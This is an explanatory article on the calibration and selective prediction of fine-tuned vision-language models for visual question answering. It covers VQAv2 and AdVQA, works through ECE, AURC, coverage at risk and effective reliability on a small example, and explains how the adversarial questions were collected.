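# Calibration and selective prediction of fine-tuned vision-language models on shifted questions such as AdVQA

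## Visual question answering, fine-tuning and distribution shift

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about images. Given a photograph and a question such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", a system returns a short text answer. Most current systems are vision-language models, which are neural networks that take both images and text as input. They learn first from millions of captioned images (pretraining) and then from a dataset of questions with known answers (fine-tuning). A fine-tuned model does best on questions that resemble the ones it learned from, but users will also ask other kinds. Whether they can rely on the model depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence in its answers matches the share that are right. It also depends on how well that confidence supports selective prediction, which means answering when confidence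 is high enough and abstaining otherwise.

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its present form. The researchers took about 200,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and paid online workers to write three questions about each. Workers had to write questions that they thought a smart robot would probably get wrong but any person could answer from the picture. Ten other people then answered each question in a brief phrase. Some questions only require recognizing what is in the picture ("What color is the cat?"), while others require a guess about the people in it ("Is this person expecting company?"). Almost 90% of the answers are a single word, which makes automatic scoring practical.

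### VQAv2 and its accuracy score

A model could answer many of the 2015 questions without the picture. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was right for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people tend to ask about things they can see.

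Their remedy became VQAv2, now the standard dataset for fine-tuning and testing. For each question, they showed a worker 24 photographs similar to the original and asked for one on which the same question made sense but had a different answer. VQAv2 has about 443,000 image-question pairs for training, 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing. It is only partly balanced, because workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the original questions. After training on the new data, a model given only the question still scored 43.0%, compared with 59.1% for the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which also used the image. Guessing from the wording therefore still produces some correct answers on VQAv2, and a model that learns to guess this way will continue to do so on questions where the method fails.

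VQA accuracy credits an answer according to how many annotators gave it. If n people in a group gave the answer, its score is

min(n / 3, 1).

The official procedure, in VQA's *Results Format Overview*, leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. Suppose ten people say what color a sofa is: five write "white", three "off-white" and two "tan". A model answers "off-white". Three of the ten groups leave out someone who wrote "off-white", so two matching answers remain and the score is 2/3. The other seven groups keep all three matching answers, so the score is 1. The average is (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 0.9. "Tan" would score 0.6 and "white" would score 1. In general, an answer given by only one annotator scores 0.3, and an answer given by at least four scores 1.

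The scoring program ignores capitals and articles and converts number words to digits, but it does not match synonyms, so "cream" would score zero for the same sofa. It can also reward contradictory answers. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, reports that for more than 13% of the yes/no questions in the original dataset, more than three annotators said "yes" and more than three said "no", so either answer earned full marks. This noise hardly changes an average over 100,000 questions, but it matters much more to someone who will tolerate one error in a hundred answers.

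### Classifiers and generators

Fine-tuning for VQA takes two main forms. In one, a classifier picks its answer from a fixed list. Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, listed the 3,129 correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training data and gave their network one output for each. Later classifiers kept this number. *ViLT* (2021) describes a light model that reads image patches and question words in a single transformer, with a small two-layer network on top to score the 3,129 answers. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Image as a Foreign Language*, pretrained BEiT-3 to fill in hidden parts of images and texts. When fine-tuned for VQA, it works much like ViLT. It encodes the image and question together, pools the result into one vector, and passes that to a final layer that scores the answers.

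Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. That suits a task with one right label per item. The sofa question has three acceptable answers, with target scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.6, and no set of numbers that sums to one can match them. Teney and colleagues therefore gave each answer its own sigmoid, which maps one score into the range from 0 to 1 regardless of the others. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, give the same reason for the sigmoids in ViLT and BEiT-3. In this design, training minimises for each question

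L = −Σⱼ [ sⱼ log ŝⱼ + (1 − sⱼ) log(1 − ŝⱼ) ],

where sⱼ is the VQA accuracy that answer j would earn and ŝⱼ is the model's output for it. Each term is smallest when ŝⱼ = sⱼ or, across questions that the model cannot tell apart, when ŝⱼ equals their average score. So the output for the chosen answer is, by design, a forecast of that answer's VQA accuracy, which is just what a confidence ought to be. Nothing in the formula makes the forecast hold on questions outside the training data.

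The list also has no correct answer for about 7% of the training questions. Teney and colleagues kept these questions, with a target of zero for every answer, and found that they helped. A classifier can learn from them to give every answer a low score, but it can never get such a question right.

A generator writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *OFA*, trained a single model for VQA, captioning and several other tasks in this way. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the image and the question. The other half, the decoder, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training minimises

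−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, image, question),

which raises the probability of the annotated answer y. Left free, a decoder can write anything. For VQAv2 the OFA team held it to the familiar 3,129 answers with a prefix tree: if the list contains "blue sky", "blue ocean" and "green", then after "blue" the model may continue only with "sky" or "ocean". The restriction added less than 0.2 points of accuracy in their test, so it did little to make OFA a better answerer. It does give OFA the same choice of answers as a classifier, which makes the two easier to compare.

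Other generators include BLIP (2022), which joins an image encoder to a text decoder that uses the image as it generates text. BLIP-2 (2023) keeps a pretrained large language model frozen and fine-tunes only the image encoder and a small connecting network. Its answers are not restricted to a fixed list. LLaVA (2023) connects an open language model to the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. PaliGemma (2024) is a compact model from Google with three billion parameters. Qwen2-VL (2024) is a family of general-purpose models with publicly downloadable weights, and Qwen3-VL (2025) is its successor. Among the classifiers, CLIP-ViL (2021) combines two older VQA networks with CLIP's image encoder.

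The models that researchers fine-tuned in the main experiments on confidence and abstention are small by the standards of late 2026. ViLT has 86 million parameters, according to *Training Vision-Language Transformers from Captions* (2022). *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) used versions of OFA with 93, 180 and 470 million. Wieczorek and colleagues used two versions of BEiT-3, both smaller than the largest, which has 1.9 billion. The largest Qwen2-VL has 72 billion, about 150 times as many as the largest of these OFA models. Small models are practical because a single server can retrain all their weights several times, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

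The absolute accuracies in these experiments are dated, but the problem they study persists in larger models. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.42 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and 0.20 for an 8-billion-parameter one, before its own correction. Those figures come from visual reasoning tasks, so they are not directly comparable with results on VQAv2.

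### What can shift

A distribution shift occurs when a model is used on images, questions and answers from a different source than its training data. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing datasets by which of these changes.

A distribution shift in visual question answering can affect only the images. Two datasets test this with photographs from which an object has been removed. The answer should stay the same if the object is irrelevant to the question, but change if the question asks how many such objects there are. A shift can also affect only the questions, as when another person phrases them differently. The distribution of answers can change while the images and questions look familiar. For example, a model may learn that the answer to questions about sport is usually "tennis", and then be tested on a set where that answer is rare. Finally, familiar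 words and objects can appear in a new combination. A model that answers "tennis" whenever the question mentions sport and the picture contains a racket might be wrong about a photograph of a racket in a shop window.

These shifts reduce accuracy by different amounts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on VQAv2 and measured 86.3% accuracy on its validation questions. Accuracy was 78.9% on rephrased questions, 71.7% on questions chosen to defeat shortcuts, and 22.9% on VizWiz, where blind people took the photographs and asked the questions.

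Researchers also distinguish near shifts from far ones, but they draw the line in different places. Huang and colleagues call a dataset "far" only if its images and texts both come from other sources, and they put OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, in this group. Dancette and colleagues instead describe OK-VQA as having the same distribution of images as VQAv2 but different questions. It is safer to specify which part of the data shifted. In AdVQA, a test set of questions that people wrote to make a VQA model answer wrongly, the shift is in the questions, since the photographs come from COCO, like those in VQAv2.

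### Adversarial questions and adversarial pixels

The word "adversarial" can refer to altered images or to questions chosen to make a model fail. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues studied the second kind. They had people look at an unaltered photograph and ask MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge, questions that a person could answer until the model made a mistake. For one picture, three other models all counted the cats correctly but got the brand of the television wrong, answering Sony, Samsung and Samsung instead of LG.

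A pixel attack searches for tiny changes to an image's colors, ideally imperceptible to people, that disrupt the model's output while the question stays the same. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports such an attack on Qwen3-VL, using 300 COCO photographs and changing each color value by at most 16 on a 255-point scale. Accuracy on VQA fell to 37.9%, and a defense designed for this kind of attack raised it to 73.8%.

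Training against computed perturbations seems to do little to protect models against hard questions written by people. Sheng and colleagues tested VILLA (2020), which adds training against small computed perturbations to an earlier model, UNITER. The large version of VILLA scored 72.3% on VQAv2 and 25.8% on AdVQA, while the large UNITER scored 73.6% and 26.9%. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but the result is what one would expect, because reading a brand name off a television is a different skill from ignoring noise. Hard questions also come up often in ordinary use, while pixel attacks happen only when someone makes them deliberately.

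### Why an accurate model may not know when it is wrong

In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) consider an assistant for people with visual impairments. If a user points a phone across the street and asks whether the pedestrian light shows "walk", a wrong "yes" is dangerous, and the user can't easily check it. Answering "I don't know" would only be a nuisance.

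Average accuracy does not measure how well a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Two models that each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly get the same leaderboard score, even if they differ in this ability. Suppose the first model's confidence is above 0.5 for all its right answers and below 0.5 for all its wrong ones. If it answers only when its confidence is above 0.5, it answers 70 questions without an error. If the second model has a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct answers.

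Fine-tuning pushes models some way towards the second kind. A model learns how confident to be from its training questions, and a large network gets far more of those right than new ones. Dancette and colleagues found that CLIP-ViL scored 87.4% on its training data and 70.7% on unseen VQAv2 questions. Confidence that matched its accuracy on the training data is therefore too high on new questions, even without a distribution shift. A shift can make this overconfidence worse, because a shortcut that worked thousands of times in training still produces a confident answer when it no longer applies.

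Highly accurate models can also be overconfident. BEiT-3 scores 84.2% on VQAv2, above the 80.8% that Sheng and colleagues report for people on the same test questions, yet Wieczorek and colleagues found it overconfident. Whitehead and colleagues measured how much this problem limits selective prediction. Their best models were over 70% accurate, so they could have answered roughly 70% of the questions almost without error if they had abstained on exactly those they would get wrong. When the models' own probabilities determined which questions to answer, they could answer fewer than 7.5% with a 1% error limit.

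## How calibration and abstention are measured

The share of questions a model can answer within a 1% error limit shows how well its confidence helps to choose which questions to answer. A person who sees "80% sure" may also want to know whether such answers are right 80% of the time. Researchers measure these two uses of confidence differently, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

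Ten answers are enough to work through the main measures by hand. From highest to lowest, the model's confidences in them are 0.98 (right), 0.95 (right), 0.92 (right), 0.90 (wrong), 0.85 (right), 0.70 (right), 0.60 (wrong), 0.55 (right), 0.40 (wrong) and 0.30 (wrong). To keep the arithmetic simple, each answer has a VQA accuracy of either 1 or 0.

### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

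P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 would then be right. A test set cannot show this directly, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore groups answers with similar confidence into bins and compares averages:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

Here nₘ of the n answers fall into bin m, accₘ is their accuracy and confₘ is their average confidence. Suppose there are two bins, split at a confidence of 0.5. The eight answers in the upper bin have an average confidence of 0.806 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.056. The two in the lower bin have an average confidence of 0.35 and are both wrong, a gap of 0.35. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.056 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.115.

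ECE matters when someone will act on the confidence value itself, such as a blind user deciding whether to also ask a friend. It measures the size of the error but not its direction, so an underconfident model could have the same ECE as the model in the example, which is overconfident in both bins. A reliability diagram, which plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence, shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

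In visual question answering, measured calibration also depends on which answers count as correct. Whitehead and colleagues accept only the most frequent human answer when they calculate ECE, while Wieczorek and colleagues compare confidence with VQA accuracy. In the earlier sofa example, "off-white" is wrong under the first rule but scores 0.9 under the second. The first study reports an ECE of 0.197 for CLIP-ViL and the second reports 0.061 for ViLT, but some of that gap may come from the different scoring rules.

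### How the bins change the result

The ten answers have an ECE of 0.115 with two bins, 0.175 with five bins of equal width, and 0.205 with ten. The last value uses the convention of Guo and colleagues, who put values on the edge between two bins in the lower one. Putting them in the upper bin raises the ECE to 0.295.

Wide bins can hide errors. If a model is overconfident at 0.85 and underconfident at 0.95, the two errors partly cancel when both values fall into one bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured error. For a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

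Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains so few answers that its accuracy depends heavily on chance. With one answer per bin, every bin's accuracy is 0 or 1, and the ten answers have an ECE of 0.325. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get a large ECE this way. For the same reason, ECE tends to fall as a test set grows, even if calibration stays the same, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. A model can therefore look worse calibrated on a small set of shifted questions than on a large VQAv2 test set partly because of the difference in size.

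These effects can change which method looks best. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of correcting a network's confidence and found that their ranking depended strongly on the calibration measure. Most networks are very confident most of the time, so one or two bins usually determine most of the ECE. Rankings changed less with the number of bins when each bin held the same number of answers. The problem is severe for language models that state their confidence in round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because most of the model's stated confidences were numbers like 90, 95 and 100.

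No choice of bins solves the problem completely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that no estimator can be accurate for every possible relation between confidence and accuracy, however large the test set. In principle, accuracy could jump up and down between neighboring confidence values. Their alternative, rankECE, avoids bins:

1. Sort the answers by confidence.
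2. For each answer, subtract its confidence from 1 if it is right or from 0 if it is wrong.
3. Multiply the results for each pair of neighbors, add up the products and divide by the number of answers.

Where a model is overconfident, neighboring differences tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. For a calibrated model, the products average to zero. The method estimates a squared error, so its values can't be compared with ordinary ECE. It gives −0.07 for the ten answers, although a true squared error can't be negative. Ten answers are too few to establish whether a model is calibrated.

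Two ECE values are comparable only if they use the same bins, the same rule for marking answers correct, and similar numbers of questions. Even then, a difference of a few thousandths is weak evidence that one method is better.

### Calibration and ranking

A model that is right on 70% of questions and always gives a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to decide which questions it should answer, because it is the same for all of them. Wieczorek and colleagues use such a model to explain why they measure calibration and selective prediction separately.

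A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be very poorly calibrated. If it gives every right answer a confidence of 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.49, its ECE is 0.49 when computed with two bins split at 0.5.

Selective prediction depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Halving every confidence in the ten-answer example would raise the two-bin ECE from 0.115 to 0.24, but the order would stay the same, so a threshold of 0.35 would select the same answers that 0.70 did before. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) concludes that a correction that only stretches or compresses the confidence scale cannot improve the ranking.

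The AUROC, a common measure of ranking alone, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The six right and four wrong answers in the example form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random confidence would give about 0.5.

Calibration and ranking are nevertheless related. The model that always says 70% might be right on 95% of questions about color and 45% of questions about counting, which makes it calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated within each group. If it instead gave 95% confidence to the color questions and 45% to the counting questions, it would be calibrated in both groups, and its confidence would rank the color questions higher. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that poor ranking does little harm if no other predictor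 in a given class can forecast the model's errors much better than the model's own confidence. If another predictor can, the ranking can be improved. Whitehead and colleagues improve it this way, by training a small network to predict whether an answer is right.

### Risk, coverage and coverage at risk

A system that can abstain compares its confidence g(x) in each answer with a threshold γ, and answers only if g(x) ≥ γ. Coverage is the share of questions it answers:

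C(γ) = (number of questions with g(x) ≥ γ) / n.

Risk is the error rate on those questions:

R(γ) = (sum of 1 − Acc(x) over the answered questions) / (number of answered questions).

Acc is VQA accuracy, so an answer that earns 0.6 counts as 0.4 of an error. Lowering the threshold through the ten answers gives these values:

| Threshold | Answer added | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
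| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.92 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.70 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.55 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Coverage at risk, or C@R, is the largest coverage that keeps risk within a limit R:

C@R = max C(γ), subject to R(γ) ≤ R.

In the example, coverage at 20% risk is 60%, with a threshold of 0.70. As coverage grows, risk jumps to 25% at the first mistake, then falls below 20% as more right answers follow. C@R takes the largest coverage that meets the risk limit. At 1% risk, coverage is only 30%, because the fourth answer is wrong.

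C@R suits an operator who has a fixed error limit and wants to know how many questions the system could answer within it. The calculation uses the test set's correct answers to pick the threshold, whereas a deployed system must use a threshold chosen earlier on other data. Wieczorek and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but explain that researchers accept it because, if each method used its own threshold, readers would have to judge both how closely the method met the risk limit and how many questions it answered. C@R is therefore good for comparing rankings, but gives an optimistic estimate of what a user will get.

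### The area under the risk-coverage curve

An operator may not yet know how much risk is acceptable. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes all levels of coverage at once. If Rₖ is the risk on the k most confident answers, then

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n.

The AURC for the ten answers is 0.189. A perfect ranking, with all six right answers first, would give 0.113. AURC cannot reach zero while the model makes mistakes, so it reflects accuracy as well as ranking. It is most useful before anyone has set a limit, for choosing between methods of estimating confidence. Papers on visual question answering usually call it AUC and give it as a percentage.

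This average barely reflects performance at very low risk. Dancette and colleagues trained two versions of their largest OFA model, one of them with additional data, and used the models' own probabilities as confidence. Their AURCs were almost identical, at 6.42% and 6.43%, but coverage at 1% risk was 20.6% for one and 16.3% for the other. Answering a fifth of the questions at about 1% risk adds only about 0.2 points to an AURC of 6.4%, and the rest comes from coverage levels that a cautious operator would not use.

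A model can even have a much better AURC but slightly lower coverage at 1% risk. In the same experiments, a smaller OFA model had an AURC of 7.99%, compared with 10.92% for CLIP-ViL, but it could answer only 3.5% of questions at 1% risk, compared with 5.0%. The difference in coverage may be due to chance, since Whitehead and colleagues measured an average of 6.8% over ten training runs of CLIP-ViL, but the example still shows that a much better AURC doesn't guarantee higher coverage at low risk.

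Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. In the ten-answer example, the mistake at 0.90 confidence raises the risk at every coverage from 40% upward and accounts for 0.110 of the total AURC of 0.189. In one of their tests on small photographs, a system scored better on AURC than its rival despite lower accuracy and worse confidence ranking. The rival had made a handful of very confident mistakes on images whose labels turned out to be ambiguous or incorrect.

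Traub and colleagues propose an alternative, AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted mistakes by all questions, including those on which the system abstains, before averaging over coverage. Using AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence methods on five of six datasets. It is a fairer summary when every level of coverage matters, but an operator with a 1% risk limit may reasonably care more about confident mistakes. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring only part of the area when some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant, though C@R is more direct when the limit is known.

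### Effective reliability

Whitehead and colleagues wanted to compare systems with thresholds chosen in advance, as they would be in use. But the systems then have slightly different risks on the test set. Suppose one system answers 26% of questions with a risk of 1.2%, and another answers 24% with a risk of 0.9%. Coverage alone does not show which is better, because the first system also makes more mistakes.

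Their solution was to put a price on a wrong answer. Effective reliability gives each question x a score:

- Φ_c(x) = Acc(x) if the system answers and Acc(x) is above 0
- Φ_c(x) = −c if the system answers and Acc(x) is 0
- Φ_c(x) = 0 if the system abstains.

The overall score Φ_c is the average over all questions. If every answer in the comparison above is fully right or fully wrong, the first system scores higher at a penalty of 10 (0.226 against 0.216), and the second scores higher at a penalty of 100 (0.022 against −0.055).

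With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, accepting all ten answers scores (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. A threshold of 0.70 accepts five right answers and one wrong one, and scores 0.4. With a penalty of 10, the same threshold scores (5 − 10) / 10 = −0.5, which is worse than never answering, and accepting all ten scores −3.4. The best threshold is then 0.92, which accepts only three answers, all of them right, and scores 0.3.

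Calibrated confidence would make the choice of threshold easy. If an answer is right with probability p and otherwise wrong, its expected score is p − c(1 − p), which is positive when

p > c / (c + 1).

The break-even confidence is 0.5 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 0.91 when it is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100. If the model is not well calibrated, the operator must find the threshold on validation questions, as Whitehead and colleagues did.

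In their results, CLIP-ViL abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. With a threshold on its own probabilities, it answered 82% of questions at a penalty of 1, 38% at 10 and 7% at 100, and scored 54.8%, 21.9% and 2.8%. When it had to answer every question, it scored 47.7%, −153% and −2,163%.

Because abstention scores zero, a model's effective reliability can be no higher than its VQA accuracy, which was 70.0% for CLIP-ViL. A model reaches this limit if it abstains exactly when its answer would earn nothing. It can still have some risk, because effective reliability penalizes only answers that no annotator gave, while risk also counts answers on which annotators disagreed. If a model calls the sofa "tan", which earns 0.6, the answer adds 0.4 of an error to the risk but raises effective reliability, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. With perfect abstention, VisualBERT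 would answer 76% of questions with a risk of 10.3%.

High penalties for wrong answers also magnify errors in the data. At a penalty of 100, one correct answer marked wrong cancels the gain from 100 correct ones. Whitehead and colleagues checked the penalized answers by hand and found that about 93% were wrong. Removing the unfair penalties did not change which confidence method ranked first. Wieczorek and colleagues found that their results were stable only up to a penalty of about 100, or down to a risk limit of about 0.5%, and reported no stricter settings.

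### Two shifted questions

Suppose the system that gave the ten answers also answers two shifted questions, both wrongly, with confidences of 0.97 and 0.93. Only one answer, at 0.98, now has higher confidence than the first mistake. Accepting the top two answers gives a risk of 50%, and accepting more never brings the risk below 33%. Coverage at 20% risk therefore drops from 60% to about 8% (1 of 12 answers).

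The outcome would have been very different if the system had made the same two mistakes with confidences of 0.45 and 0.35. The table's effective reliability scores use the thresholds that were best for the original ten answers.

| Measure | Original ten | Two mistakes at 0.97 and 0.93 | Two mistakes at 0.45 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| ECE, two bins | 0.115 | 0.254 | 0.163 |
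| Coverage at 20% risk | 60% | 8% | 50% |
| AURC | 0.189 | 0.403 | 0.237 |
| Effective reliability, cost 1 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Effective reliability, cost 10 | 0.30 | −1.42 | 0.25 |

Accuracy is the same in both shifted cases, so it cannot show whether the system's confidence fell on the harder new questions. If confidence falls along with accuracy, the system abstains on both new questions and loses little. If confidence stays high, the mistakes are mixed in with the system's best answers, and any threshold that removes them also removes right answers.

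Coverage of 8% at 20% risk still understates the danger, because reaching it requires someone to raise the threshold to 0.98 after seeing the mistakes. If an operator kept the old threshold of 0.70, coverage would rise from 60% to 67%, which looks like an improvement, but risk would more than double, from 17% to 38%. Effective reliability captures this because it is calculated at the old threshold, and Dancette and colleagues consider it especially important under shift for that reason. With a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer, the system that scored 0.30 on the original questions now does worse than one that never answers.

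## Choosing the shifted questions: AdVQA and other test sets

In the ten-answer example, two new mistakes either sharply reduced the system's coverage or barely changed it, depending on how confident the system was in them. Test results under shift therefore depend heavily on which shifted questions the tester picks. Dancette et al. and Wieczorek et al. both picked AdVQA. Other datasets change other things, and VQA-CP involves almost no shift for a model fine-tuned on the ordinary VQAv2 training set.

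### How people wrote AdVQA's questions

Sheng and colleagues collected AdVQA on Dynabench, a platform where people write test questions while a model answers them live. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided the work into three stages:

1. **Writing.** A worker looked at a COCO photograph and typed a question, which MoViE+MCAN answered at once. The worker went on until the model gave a wrong answer or at least ten questions had failed to fool it. Workers could skip a photograph after three failures, and a magnifier let them ask about small details.
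2. **Checking.** Two other people decided whether the model's answer was really wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" needs no image. "What is the person doing?" has no clear answer if several people are doing different things. A third person settled disagreements.
3. **Answering.** Ten people answered each remaining question in a few words, as for VQAv2, or marked it "unanswerable". The researchers slipped in questions with known answers to catch careless annotators.

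Workers had to pass a quiz before starting. They earned a bonus only if the checkers agreed that the question was valid and that the model had answered it incorrectly, so vague questions earned no bonus even when the model got them wrong.

In the first version of the dataset, from June 2021, workers made 75,669 attempts and claimed 33,074 successes. Checkers confirmed 28,522 of these, or 38% of all attempts. Sheng and colleagues report that each confirmed question took an average of 5.25 tries and just under four minutes. Dividing attempts by confirmed questions gives only 2.7, so the two figures must be based on different ways of counting tries. By either figure, the model was easy to fool. In a similar project on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, people succeeded in only 9.5% of attempts.

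The dataset grew before its formal publication later that year. For the final version, Sheng and colleagues sampled 46,807 questions from 75,571 confirmed successes in 208,932 attempts. They used 10,000 for validation, two per photograph, and 36,807 for testing, one per photograph. The *AdVQA* copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has human answers only for the validation questions, so most outside researchers can test only on those. Papers quote figures from both the earlier and final versions, and the scores differ by several points.

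### The first results

The models of 2021 are out of date, but their scores help explain what AdVQA tests. In the first version, most models that scored between 64% and 74% on VQAv2 scored between 25% and 29% on AdVQA, while people scored 91%. The VQAv2 column in this table also comes from the first version.

| System | VQAv2 | AdVQA, first version | AdVQA, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
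| Most common answer for each question type | not reported | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| BERT, which sees only the question | 39.5% | 26.9% | 30.2% |
| VisualBERT | 70.4% | 28.7% | 32.0% |
| UNITER, large version | 73.6% | 26.9% | 29.7% |
| M4C, which reads text in images | 67.7% | 33.5% | 36.6% |
| MoViE+MCAN, the model that workers tried to fool | 73.6% | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again with another seed | 71.4% | 26.6% | 30.0% |

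The second row is a baseline that always answers "no" to yes/no questions, "2" to questions about numbers and "unanswerable" to everything else. It did about as well as most of the neural networks. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, because it is given each question's type and its answers come from AdVQA itself. But BERT, which had neither advantage and no access to the images, also scored close to the models that used them.

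Using the image did help with some questions. On those that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no, VisualBERT scored 17.7% in the first version, against 9.3% for the baseline. On yes/no questions, it scored 55.5%, lower than the 62.3% from always answering "no". Because of how workers collected the yes/no questions, MoViE+MCAN got every one of them wrong. If the right answer is clear, another model is therefore right exactly when it disagrees with MoViE+MCAN, so accuracy on AdVQA's yes/no questions mostly measures how often a model disagrees with that one older model.

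People did better on AdVQA than on VQAv2, perhaps because workers had to write specific questions to be sure that the model had failed. At least three annotators gave the same answer for 97.7% of the validation questions in the first version of AdVQA, compared with 93.4% in VQAv2. Clearer answers are useful for testing at a 1% risk limit. Some questions are still ambiguous, especially those that involve counting. When asked how many people were in a room, five annotators said six, three said seven, one said five and one said eight, so a model that answers "7" scores 0.9 out of 1.

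### What selection against one model does

The two MoViE+MCAN models have the same design, but one scored 10.3% on AdVQA and the other 26.6%. They differ in the seed, which sets the random choices made during training, so they make partly different mistakes. AdVQA contains only questions that the first model got wrong. The second model avoids some of those mistakes because they came from random choices in the first model's training.

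The first model's score therefore reflects how the questions were filtered rather than the model's ability. It is above zero only because VQA accuracy gives credit for answers on which annotators disagree. On questions where all annotators gave the same answer, the model scored about 0.1%.

Sheng and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. They saved each of the other models at the point in training where it did best on AdVQA's validation questions, which they could not do for the model that workers were trying to fool. This may have helped the second model a little, but it seems unlikely to explain a 16-point gap.

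The second model's accuracy still fell from 71.4% on VQAv2 to 26.6% on AdVQA, so the two models must share most of their mistakes. If their mistakes had been unrelated, keeping only the questions the first model got wrong would not have lowered the second model's accuracy below its level on all the workers' questions. Those questions were moderately difficult. Workers claimed to have fooled the first model in 44% of attempts, so it apparently answered more than half of their questions correctly before the filter removed them.

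AdVQA is a collection of failures that many models share, and it leaves out the hard questions that MoViE+MCAN got right. A model that scores 27% on it would therefore not necessarily fail on 73% of the questions from people trying to fool it. AdVQA also puts models that resemble MoViE+MCAN at a disadvantage, which makes comparisons between different models less reliable. Comparing two ways of estimating confidence in the same model's answers is safer, because the answers and mistakes are identical.

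### Reading, counting and missing answers

Workers soon learned which kinds of questions the model tended to get wrong. In the first version's test set, 42% of questions have a number as their answer and 18% are yes/no questions, compared with 12% and 38% in VQAv2. In the final validation set, 28% of questions begin with "how many".

Many other questions require reading text in the image. Sheng and colleagues ran text-recognition software on the photographs, and its output contained the right answer to 15.4% of the first version's validation questions, allowing for one wrong character. For example, one question asks what is written on the side of a boat, and all ten annotators answered "sanssouci".

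M4C, a model built to use such text, scored higher than the other models on both versions, although several of them beat it on VQAv2. Its ability to read may not explain its lead. In the first version, M4C led VisualBERT by about five points on questions about numbers and on open questions, as expected if it was reading signs and labels. In the final version, it led by less than a point on both types and by eight points on yes/no questions. Reading text cannot be the main obstacle, since M4C still scored more than 50 points below people.

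Sheng and colleagues also noted what each of 50 validation questions required. They found that 17 needed an understanding of position, 16 needed reading, 10 needed color and 5 needed outside knowledge. Only one needed counting, which seems too low given the 28% of questions that begin with "how many". A random sample of 50 should contain about 14 of those, so these counts are only a rough guide.

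Classifiers such as ViLT and BEiT-3 choose from a fixed list of answers, which makes AdVQA especially hard for them. A standard list made for VQAv2 lacks the right answer for 23% of the validation questions in AdVQA's first version, compared with only about 7% in VQAv2's training data. It has no entry for "sanssouci", or even for "pub", which ten annotators read on another sign. A classifier with this list cannot answer those 23% correctly, so it should abstain on all of them.

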